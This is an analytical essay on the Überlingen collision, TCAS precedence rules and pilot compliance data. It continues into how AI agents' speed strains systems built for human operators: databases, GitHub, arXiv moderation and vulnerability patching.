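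- Skyguide's management did not make sure that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night.
- For years, management had also tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

German law barred the investigators from assigning blame, which was left to separate criminal trials. Journalists drew different conclusions from the same report. Swissinfo presented the accident as mainly human error by the controller and the Tupolev's pilots. FlightGlobal wrote that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and that only the Boeing's crew escaped criticism.

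There is a good case for crew error, because the Tupolev's manual prohibited what its pilots did, and the copilot raised the conflict while they still had more than 30 seconds. Switzerland also wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, that the crew had descended through their assigned altitude of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute. This argument is weaker, because the aircraft collided only 110 feet below that altitude and would have been dangerously close even if the crew had leveled off perfectly.

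In a statement in the same appendices, Russia argued that its crew could not have followed the RA because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported the other aircraft above them. The recorded data do not support this for the first RA. The Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when TCAS issued the climb RA, and took roughly 20 seconds to reach 35,500. The controller's misleading report came 17 seconds after the RA, so it might help explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they first chose to descend.

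The evidence better supports the other reading, that the crew lacked a rule for which order to obey. The BFU found no clear directive for this conflict in either the Tupolev operator's regulations or ICAO's documents. It also thought the instructor's decision was understandable from his position, and that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Seventeen months earlier, pilots from another country and another airline had also kept following the controller's instruction to descend when TCAS told them to climb. The two cases make it hard to attribute the decision to one instructor's personality or one airline's training, but they are too few to show how often crews did this, especially since investigators mostly hear of encounters that go badly.

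The missing rule does not fully excuse the Tupolev's crew, though. The FAA reports that investigators found both crews were following procedures from their own training. That is fair to the Boeing's crew but a little generous to the Tupolev's, who obeyed one part of their manual by breaking another. The manual contained two instructions that could conflict, and no way to choose between them in a few seconds.

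Neither reading explains why the aircraft came so close. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, put more emphasis on preparation for the technical work. Johnson complained that the BFU had said little about how Skyguide should have assessed the risks beforehand. Two of the BFU's recommendations, on planning maintenance and providing backup telephones, did not correspond to any of the causes it had listed. This criticism is substantial because the BFU itself believed that the controller could have separated the aircraft before TCAS became involved if the visual alert had been working. Nobody would then have had to resolve the contradiction in the manuals that night.

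Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it. Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet in its descent, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

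A worldwide rule that pilots follow the controller over TCAS would also have removed this contradiction, but TCAS would then no longer have guarded against controllers' mistakes. In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an RA even if a controller had told them otherwise, and ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003.

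## What aviation changed afterwards, and how far pilots complied

ICAO's rule of November 2003 settled which order a pilot must obey when TCAS and a controller disagree. Over the next dozen years, regulators and manufacturers changed what pilots tell controllers, how TCAS selects its orders, and whether a person has to fly the manoeuvre. These remedies depend on pilots following resolution advisories (RAs) more often than they do, though compliance is not as low as some widely quoted figures suggest.

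### The precedence rule and the controller

*ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, quotes the European version of the rule. The pilot must begin the manoeuvre immediately unless it would endanger the aircraft, must follow the direction TCAS indicates even against a controller's instruction, and must never move in the opposite direction. A crew with a good reason not to follow a climb instruction from TCAS can therefore stay level but can't descend.

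The argument for ranking TCAS above the controller is mostly about speed. TCAS recalculates every second, while a controller has to spot the conflict on a slower radar display, work out a solution and explain it over a frequency that other pilots may be using. TCAS has also already coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, so a pilot who obeys the controller instead undoes the plan for both. In *Resolution advisories* (2025), the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL) repeats the rule that pilots must obey an RA at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control.

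A firm rule also protects the pilot who obeys it. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists "fear of later FAA scrutiny" among the reasons a crew might be reluctant to leave its assigned flight path.

ICAO simplified the radio calls in 2007. Crews had previously reported the direction of the manoeuvre, as in "TCAS descent", but now they say only "TCAS RA". The controller replies "Roger" and must stop giving that aircraft instructions, and so has less need to know the direction. A pilot who receives an instruction anyway answers "Unable, TCAS RA". When the danger has passed, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict", and the pilot repeats those words to the controller and reports returning to the assigned altitude and route.

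ICAO's procedures also suspend the controller's responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. Controllers already had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported an RA, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible for its separation. The suspension begins when the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the RA, or when the pilot reports the RA. It also covers any other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects, and it ends once the controller knows that the crew has returned to its clearance or accepted a new one. An aircraft may leave its clearance several seconds before the pilot can report the RA, and during that time the controller may keep giving instructions without knowing that the responsibility has lapsed.

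### TCAS version 7.1

The European Union required version 7.1 of TCAS in new aircraft from March 2012 and in all airliners by December 2015. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes two faults in version 7.0 that version 7.1 corrected.

One fault, which had mattered over Überlingen, was that version 7.0 could not reverse an RA while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. When version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not responding correctly, it reverses the RA for the crew that is complying, with a call such as "Climb, climb now". It also changes the other crew's RA to match what that crew is already doing, so only the complying crew has to change what it is doing.

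TCAS makes this reversal only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA, to give the pilot time to comply with it, and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen the RAs came 36 seconds before impact, so these limits would have allowed a reversal between 26 and 4 seconds before impact.

The other fault was an order that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot of a climbing or descending aircraft should reduce vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet per minute, depending on the situation. It made up as many as two-thirds of all RAs. The wording doesn't specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed, and Eurocontrol reports many cases in which pilots increased it. Version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off" instead, which always means zero feet per minute and calls for a manoeuvre that pilots perform on every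 flight.

### Informing the controller and automating the response

These changes do not help a controller who is unaware of the RA. Aircraft can send RAs to the ground automatically, and Eurocontrol has studied whether to show controllers a simplified version on their screens, including in an experiment described in its *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). Such displays have not become the norm. According to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink*, controllers typically learn of an RA only if and when a pilot reports it.

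An automatic display would be delayed too, because the message has to wait for the radar to sweep past the aircraft. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) puts that delay at up to three seconds. In 2002, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent, so the improvement could be large.

Airbus developed an autopilot mode that flies the RA itself, and by 2017 it was available on every Airbus type except the A340. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can fly the same manoeuvre by following guidance on the cockpit display. The autopilot starts the manoeuvre without delay and aims for 200 feet per minute more than the vertical speed ordered, so the crew can more easily see that it is responding. The autopilot mode was the only cockpit safeguard Eurocontrol found that could limit the harm when pilots don't follow an RA correctly.

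Airbus has also tried to prevent unnecessary RAs. When an aircraft climbs fast towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may predict a collision even though the crew is about to level off. A second autopilot function slows the climb as soon as the traffic advisory sounds, so that TCAS does not issue an RA.

### Nine million flight hours of radar data

The automatic messages that most controllers never see let Eurocontrol check how pilots respond to RAs. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Drozdowski and Michalski had earlier calculated that one RA occurs every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

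The study examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds. It could not score 144 of them, because the radar messages do not include the vertical speed limits involved. Michalski and Drozdowski scored the rest in two ways:

- Method A follows guidance from Eurocontrol and the airlines' trade body, IATA. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the RA with the speed that TCAS ordered.
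- Method B compares the vertical speed with what the standard pilot in TCAS's own calculations could have achieved by then, given how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending at the start.

Methods A and B also define "opposite" differently. In Method A, a response can count as opposite while the aircraft is still moving the wrong way, even if the pilot is correcting this. In Method B, the pilot must have changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

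| | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAs scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | no such category | no such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The main Method B results cover only 894 RAs because they leave out some of the shorter "level off" orders. This makes little difference to the compliance rate. In the study's breakdown by country of registration, which applies Method B to 1,029 RAs, pilots followed 561, which is also 55 per cent.

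The study's first edition, in 2020, used only Method A. FlightGlobal reported that the study found pilots had flown in the opposite direction to a third of RAs, and that international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend of non-compliance alarming.

### Why the 8-second score misleads

A pilot can follow the standard model exactly and still take more than 8 seconds to reach the ordered vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is flying level when TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The standard model allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to accelerate, for a total of 8.1 seconds. The scoring guidance allows a tolerance of 300 feet per minute, which is just enough for this pilot to pass, but it may not be enough for the many aircraft that are already climbing or descending fast when the RA comes.

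About two-thirds of the RAs in the study were "level off" orders, but these account for 315 of the 348 responses that Method A scored as opposite at 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski calculated that the "level off" cases scored as opposite had an average vertical speed of more than 2,100 feet per minute at the time of the RA. A standard pilot climbing at 2,100 would still be climbing at about 650 after 8 seconds and would level off after about 9.4, so Method A can count that pilot as flying the wrong way.

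The radar introduces an error in the pilots' favour. The 8 seconds are counted from when the message reaches the ground, so up to 11 seconds may have passed since the RA by the time they end.

Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses, but want data recorded on board aircraft before deciding which method is better. Others have since adopted Method B. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which airlines can use to score a response afterwards, offers only Method B and describes it as "more sophisticated and nuanced".

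### What survives the correction

By 12 seconds, the standard pilot has had time to change vertical speed by almost 3,400 feet per minute, which is enough for nearly any RA. Both methods then show that pilots had flown about 45 per cent of RAs incorrectly. Most of these pilots responded too slowly, too weakly or too strongly. Method B's estimate for manoeuvres in the wrong direction, whether deliberate or mistaken, is about 1 per cent. Manoeuvres of this kind contributed to the Überlingen collision.

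Slow responses to "level off" orders are often harmless, because many of the aircraft would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots may wait until they reach their assigned altitude before levelling off. In one example, the pilot complied more than 20 seconds after the order, and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart vertically.

Compliance with orders to climb or descend is more worrying. Under Method B, pilots followed 29 per cent of climb orders and 34 per cent of descend orders at 8 seconds, and 21 and 31 per cent at 12 seconds. For nearly a quarter of each type of order, the radar showed no response. Compliance was worst among aircraft in level flight, even though their pilots did not have to stop a climb or descent first. Of 38 such aircraft, 2 followed the order fully and 24 did not respond. The sample is small, but the scoring method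 is unlikely to explain this result.

These figures also help to check the estimates of how much TCAS reduces collision risk. Londner and Moss assumed in their more pessimistic simulations that pilots respond to 66 per cent of orders to climb or descend. That assumption looks reasonable, because pilots in the radar data at least moved in the right direction in about 73 per cent of these cases. But the simulated pilots who responded did so at full strength, while fewer than half of the real ones did.

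Weak responses appear to reduce separation. Michalski and Drozdowski compared encounters in which aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. After a climb order, the vertical distance averaged 625 feet when pilots followed it and 297 feet when they did not respond, and in one case it was 24 feet. Pilots followed the order in only two of these encounters, so the averages are very uncertain. Michalski and Drozdowski could not determine how much non-compliance raises the risk of collision.

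It also gives little evidence on how well the new reversal logic works. Among second RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, only five were reversals, and pilots followed two of them.

No later study on this scale appears to have replaced these results. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, revised in March 2025, still relies on them. Airlines monitor their own crews but seldom publish the results. IATA planned to add Method B indicators to its safety dashboard in 2025, which would let participating airlines track compliance. According to BAZL, pilots in Switzerland have reported more RAs since 2022 than before, but that count does not measure how pilots responded.

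### What pilots say about their reasons

Radar cannot show why a pilot did not follow an RA. Eurocontrol asked pilots directly in a 2017 survey, partly because existing estimates of non-compliance ranged from 1 to 35 per cent. The lowest estimate came from keyword searches of incident databases. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study in which about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 per cent for follow-up alarms. The methods differ too much for the figures to show whether compliance has improved.

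The survey received 3,800 responses. Of the pilots who had encountered an RA in the previous five years, about 15 per cent recalled at least one that they had not followed, or had not followed precisely. Eurocontrol estimated that pilots had not followed around 11 per cent of all RAs. This estimate is far below the radar figure, perhaps because pilots who responded weakly believed that they had complied. The survey was also voluntary, and pilots may have been reluctant to report breaking a rule.

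The most common reason, given by 59 of 131 pilots, was that they could see the other aircraft and chose to avoid it themselves. Another 20 said the RA ended before they could respond, and 14 cited the ground. Only 5 cited a contradictory instruction from a controller. This may mean the 2003 rule works, but such contradictions could also be rare, and the survey did not count the cases in which pilots faced one and obeyed TCAS.

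The rule has not eliminated the problem. In June 2011, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, a controller's error put an Airbus and a small business jet on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. TCAS ordered the business jet to climb, but its crew followed a controller's clearance to descend, contrary to their company's procedures. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Both business jet pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and investigators could not explain their decision.

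Relying on sight is risky because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may misjudge its movement. Eurocontrol describes a business jet whose crew ignored an RA to climb because they could see a small Cessna, but had not noticed that it was descending too. The aircraft passed 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. Obeying the RA would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

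Visual contact probably doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, though. Almost half of the RAs that surveyed pilots had not followed occurred below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see, but the radar study also found plenty of non-compliance at cruising altitudes. Michalski and Drozdowski say this contradicts the usual belief that sight is the main reason.

### Training, displays and automatic responses in the simulator

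Researchers at Georgia Tech tested several possible remedies. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) summarises experiments in which airline pilots flew a simulator in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas–Fort Worth, with a controller directing them. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of each RA's duration, but they complied fully in only 68 per cent of runs. As with the two radar methods, how good compliance looks depends heavily on how it is measured. Pritchett and Fleming had urged the pilots to use their best judgment, which may have encouraged them to treat RAs as advice.

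Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. *Improving pilot understanding of TCAS through the traffic situation display*, from the same university, describes features such as a vertical view of the traffic and a prediction of the safe altitude. Pilots might welcome this information, but the results give no reason to expect that they would obey TCAS more often if they had it.

Training helped more. Most programmes present an RA as an isolated event, but in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, Fleming and Pritchett (2015) had pilots practise in situations where the controller and TCAS gave conflicting information. In an experiment with 34 pilots, this training increased compliance during these conflicts, but the trained and untrained groups did not differ significantly in the overall share of time they complied. In a related evaluation,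 *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*, Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) found that training also reduced overly sharp manoeuvres, which have injured passengers and crew.

Airlines' training may not prepare pilots for the hardest cases. In Eurocontrol's survey, only about 30 per cent of pilots had practised RAs that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, and none reported practising a reversal. Of the pilots who described an RA they had not followed, 58 per cent said their instructors warned them before a simulated RA, against 46 per cent of those who had followed theirs. Eurocontrol takes this to mean that surprise makes training more effective, but airlines that give no warning may also train their crews better in other ways.

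Letting the autopilot fly the RA does not guarantee compliance, because the pilot can still switch it off. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots let the autopilot complete the manoeuvre in 83 per cent of runs in one of the Georgia Tech experiments. In most of the runs where they disconnected it, the RA was confusing and the controller had given a conflicting instruction. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports that automation raised compliance overall, but that pilots switched it off in some of the situations where they had previously flown the wrong manoeuvre by hand. Compliance fell sharply for RAs that required a climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

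Automation also created a new difficulty, because pilots had trouble remembering after the conflict which autopilot settings they had been using. The automatic manoeuvre had also in effect erased speed or altitude targets the controller had given them.

### When the signal is wrong

Giving TCAS priority over the controller is safe only if the radio signals that TCAS receives are accurate. If they are false, the pilot may get a convincing order to avoid an aircraft that does not exist, and the controller is not supposed to interfere, even if they can see that no aircraft is there.

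In March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS collision alerts when no other aircraft were nearby. Senator Ted Cruz later said that government tests of counter-drone equipment had interfered with TCAS. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who work in flight operations, ran a headline asking whether TCAS could be vulnerable to cyber attack. That January, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, had warned of a weakness in how TCAS handles incoming signals, although it considered an attack outside a laboratory unlikely.

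The case for the precedence rule still holds despite these reports. The manoeuvre is usually gentle, so a false RA will normally change an aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet or make the crew abandon a landing, while ignoring a real one could cause a collision. As long as false RAs are rare, pilots are safer obeying every RA. Obeying would be riskier if someone could produce false RAs at will, since they could send an aircraft towards another one or the ground.

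The rule lets pilots refuse an RA that would endanger the aircraft, but they have about five seconds to decide, and the survey suggests they already trust their own judgment too readily. Frequent false alerts would probably make this worse. Six of the 131 pilots who gave Eurocontrol a reason for not following an RA said they did not trust the system.

The rule also fails when TCAS cannot issue an RA. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4 per cent had no working TCAS and another 0.6 per cent had it in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. They believe most of the crews in the second group had selected that mode by mistake. Their displays still showed the surrounding traffic, so the mistake was easy to miss.

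## The assumption that operators work at human speed

Many software systems are safe only if their operators don't work too fast. Human slowness limits the load on these systems, the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices it, and the amount of work that reaches the people who check it. The designers of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, had the opposite concern and had to plan for a pilot who might respond too slowly.

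### Backlogs and halt times

When work arrives faster than a team or a computer can handle it, the excess accumulates:

backlog growth = (arrivals per day − capacity per day) × number of days

Suppose a team of reviewers can check 50 changes a day and receives 45. If arrivals rise by a third, to 60, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. Once arrivals return to 45, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a day, so clearing it takes another 40 working days.

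A different formula applies to mistakes:

actions before a stop = actions per second × halt time in seconds

The halt time is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment someone or something stops the operator. If a clerk enters a wrong price every 30 seconds and a colleague steps in after 90 seconds, three prices are wrong. An agent that makes two changes a second would enter 180 wrong prices in the same time. Stripe's cap of 25 requests a second would not slow this agent. To limit the damage to three prices, the colleague would have to stop the agent within 1.5 seconds, barely enough time to read an error message.

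The formula treats every action as equally harmful. A single command can delete a whole database, and then the operator's speed hardly matters. Speed matters most when the harm consists of many small errors, such as wrong refunds or overwritten records. The formula also understates the clerk's advantage, because someone who spends 30 seconds on each price may notice the first mistake before making another. An agent that checks its work after every step has the same chance, but one that writes a loop to change all the prices does not.

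### Load on databases

People query a company's database now and then, and ordinary applications send queries that a programmer chose in advance. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) expect that an agent that doesn't know how the data is organised will instead send many small queries to find out, then try partial answers and check them. They call this "agentic speculation".

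Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks, twice each, that required combining information from two separate databases. In one task, the model had to clean up customer records from one database and match them with user activity in the other. On average, o3 sent 12.67 queries per attempt, and only 1.26 of them tried to answer the whole question. Most of the others explored the tables and columns or tried out part of an answer. About half of the attempts ended in a correct answer. With hints about where to find the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries.

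A modern database can easily handle a dozen queries, but the load could become heavy if users put many agents on the same question. They have a reason to do so, because in another experiment, on a standard set of database questions, the success rate rose by 14 to 70 per cent as models made more attempts. If 50 agents each sent as many queries as o3 did, one question would produce more than 600 queries.

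Much of that work would be repetition. Liu and colleagues compared 50 attempts by one model at the same question and found that often less than 10 to 20 per cent of the pieces of work were distinct. They propose databases that share the repeated work between agents and warn an agent how much computation a query is likely to need before running it. Agents would also attach a short note on what they are trying to find out, since a rough answer is often enough in the early stages.

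*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the Berkeley one, disputes how much of this redesign will be necessary. It compared o3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, on a test of multi-step data analysis. The newer model needed about a quarter as many turns per task, where a turn is one round of acting and receiving the result. It used fewer turns for analysis and for recovering from errors. Exploring the data remained a substantial part of the work, because a model cannot predict how a particular company has organised its tables.

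This is good evidence that agents are wasting less effort on each task. It is less clear whether the load on databases falls, because total load is the number of tasks multiplied by the queries per task. A fourfold reduction in queries per task leaves the load unchanged if companies give agents four times as many tasks, which cheaper and more accurate agents would encourage.

### Load on GitHub

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, has seen growth on that scale. According to *An update on GitHub availability* (2026), the company began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because work by coding agents had accelerated sharply since December.

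Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reported 7.4 billion a month, six times as many as a year earlier, though GitHub may have counted these commits differently. GitHub added the 4 million processor cores during the year to keep up.

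On 17 August, many of GitHub's services failed for more than seven and a half hours. According to GitHub's monthly availability report (2026), a new peak in traffic overwhelmed the machines that distribute requests in one data centre, and a component that should have expanded with demand did not. Logins and other identity checks began to fail. Some client programs had a bug that made them retry failed requests too aggressively, which added traffic to an already overloaded service. Engineers had to block some of those requests and then let traffic back in gradually.

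Retries make an overload worse than the backlog formula predicts, because the formula treats arrivals and capacity as independent. At GitHub, falling capacity caused more arrivals. Something similar had happened on 6 August, when machines that run automated jobs got stuck retrying jobs that were no longer valid, and the backlog made itself worse. A person who keeps getting an error message, by contrast, usually gives up for a while.

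GitHub's database for automated jobs also became overloaded on 26 August, after a burst of events arrived at a busy time of day. Engineers had to slow the incoming work by hand because GitHub had no automatic way to do this, and their first limit was too high to protect the database. GitHub has since decided to add an automatic limit.

Agents probably account for much of the growth, but not all of it. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17 per cent to more than 40 per cent. Those figures imply that the total rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, so agents' drafts made up more than half of the increase. The rest may include a lot of code that people wrote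 with AI's help.

More traffic also only partly explains the outages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that GitHub was moving from its own data centres to Microsoft's Azure cloud at the same time, which is difficult even when traffic is steady. GitHub suspected that a botnet attack caused a search failure in April, and a fault at a cloud provider set off an incident on 20 August. The problems have continued, with eight incidents in October (Oleksy, 2026, *GitHub availability report*), up from five in August, though these counts don't reflect how serious each incident was.

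### How far a mistake spreads

A fault at GitHub illustrates the halt-time formula, although no AI agent caused it. Busy projects use a merge queue, which automatically combines approved pull requests in order. On 23 April, GitHub's merge queue began combining some groups of pull requests incorrectly, so each new merge could silently undo earlier changes. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 projects. GitHub still had all the original commits, but it could not safely repair every project automatically.

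The number of damaged pull requests depended on how long the fault lasted and how fast projects were merging them. Tom's Hardware reports that merged pull requests quadrupled in the year to October. If GitHub's engineers took just as long to fix a similar fault after such an increase, it would damage about four times as many pull requests.

Working out what to stop can also take longer. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines a database that slows down at 2:17 a.m. One agent doubles its capacity, a cost-cutting agent mistakes this for waste and starts removing capacity, and a third agent sends the database more traffic. By 2:19 it is down. The agents act before the engineer on call has finished reading the first alert, and reconstructing those two minutes takes three days because every decision in the agents' logs looks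 sensible.

Vaccaro invented this case, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Vaccaro also cites three real outages from 2025, at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, that automated systems caused together even though most of the steps were correct. Those systems followed fixed rules. Agents that make their own decisions could plausibly interact in more ways, but for now this is an extrapolation.

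Vaccaro also notes that engineers already manage some of this risk with staged rollouts, in which they apply a change to a small share of machines, then wait before continuing. The wait gives errors time to appear. If a bad change takes ten minutes to cause visible errors, an engineer who waits an hour between stages will catch it on the first few machines, but an agent that moves on after 30 seconds without errors could have changed every machine by the time they appear. If the procedure didn't specify how long to wait, the agent would still have followed it.

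### The people who check

The research site arXiv wrote down a limit of this kind after its old one stopped working. Researchers use arXiv to share papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, so moderators only had to restrict the few who were well above it.

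In September 2016 arXiv received 9,869 submissions. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, reaching 20,569 in September 2024, and two years to double again, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some stages of research faster and easier.

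Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter at most two papers a month. This turns the assumption that submitters work at human speed into a requirement. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. According to Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the limit, submitters may also have no more than three active submissions at once, and rejected papers count towards their monthly total.

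Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October. But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. One month is too short to tell whether the limit slowed the growth.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. A group of 50 researchers could still submit 100 papers a month. The rule works best against a person who uses AI to produce papers in bulk and has no co-authors willing to submit them.

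Avasthi objects that the limit ties the amount of new science on arXiv to the moderators' time rather than to how much science people are doing. With AI tools and automated laboratories, some researchers can now get from a question to a result in days. This is a good argument against a permanent limit but a weaker one against a stopgap, because moderators' time would restrict what arXiv can publish anyway. Without a limit, the queue would grow or the checks would become more careless.

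arXiv had already tried to deter bad papers directly. In May 2026 it announced a ban for authors who submit AI-generated content without checking it. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce this at scale. Someone has to read a paper closely to find out that it is nonsense, so the ban uses up the very time it is supposed to save. Counting papers takes almost no time, but the count treats good and bad papers alike.

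SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI itself for about three months from November 2025. Its director explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give the site time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). A paper's topic is easy to check too, and this rule also excluded good work.

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, have a similar problem when deciding which changes to accept from strangers. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, 2026) describes a GitHub report from February 2026 on a widening gap between contributors and maintainers. One complaint in the report is "AI slop", meaning low-quality, automatically generated pull requests that take up maintainers' time and add nothing. GitHub gained 36 million developers in 2025, so newcomers would probably have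 increased the workload even without agents.

If people spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 110 million pull requests that agents drafted in September, the reviews would take about 18 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 115,000 people. The actual burden on maintainers is much smaller, because many of these pull requests are for private projects or for projects whose owners asked an agent for the change.

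Maintainers can ignore most unwanted code without much risk, but they can't safely ignore reports of security flaws. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for websites, were sorting through AI-assisted reports, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026). AI-assisted research had just helped to identify two critical flaws. A limit like arXiv's would have been dangerous here, because the third report from the same person might describe a serious flaw.

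### Deadlines for fixing flaws

The usual way of handling a security flaw depends on attackers being slow. A researcher who finds one reports it privately, the maintainers write a fix, and they agree on a date to publish it. Attackers can then study the fix, work out what the flaw was, and write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it. Meanwhile, the owners of affected computers install the fix. An owner's period of exposure, counting both times from publication, is

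exposure = time until the owner installs the fix − time until attackers have an exploit

If attackers need ten days to write an exploit and the owner installs the fix after seven, the owner has three days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, an owner who still takes seven days is exposed for six. The three-day margin was an unplanned result of how long skilled people took to do the work on each side.

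The two PHP flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites, and the flaws were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details leaked before the planned publication date. PHP released its fixes on 21 October 2026.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before then, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. The attackers' time in the formula was therefore negative, and even an owner who installed the fix on the first day could have been exposed for four days. However,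 an early attempt may not have been a working exploit.

The leak explains some of this, and leaks happened long before AI. But *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said the most advanced AI models had made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit. If they are right, the difficulty of that work had helped protect PHP's users for years.

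Much of the defenders' delay came from tasks other than writing code. According to InfoQ, people who run websites spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell that it had worked. Updating WordPress, a popular website system built on PHP, did not fix the flaws, so an owner could update it and remain exposed. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took its own website offline as a precaution.

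On the day PHP released its fixes, the security firm WatchTowr reported attempts to exploit both flaws, but according to Alspach it did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by 26 October. Quick patching may have helped, or the exploit may have been harder to use on real websites. Some victims may also not have noticed yet, since careful attackers try to stay hidden.

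### Agents as checkers

One reply is that agents can also do the checking, which would raise the capacity in the backlog formula along with the arrivals and could shorten the halt time. The PHP emergency offers some support. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its most advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If the details had not leaked, the maintainers could have published the fix before attackers knew where to look.

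The reply is strongest where a checker can test the result. An agent that reports a security flaw can include an exploit, and the maintainer can confirm the flaw by checking whether the exploit gives access to a test server. Load is also easy to measure, and limiting it doesn't require AI. GitHub's planned mechanism would slow incoming work as soon as the database shows signs of stress, whereas in August its engineers had to notice the problem and adjust the limits themselves.

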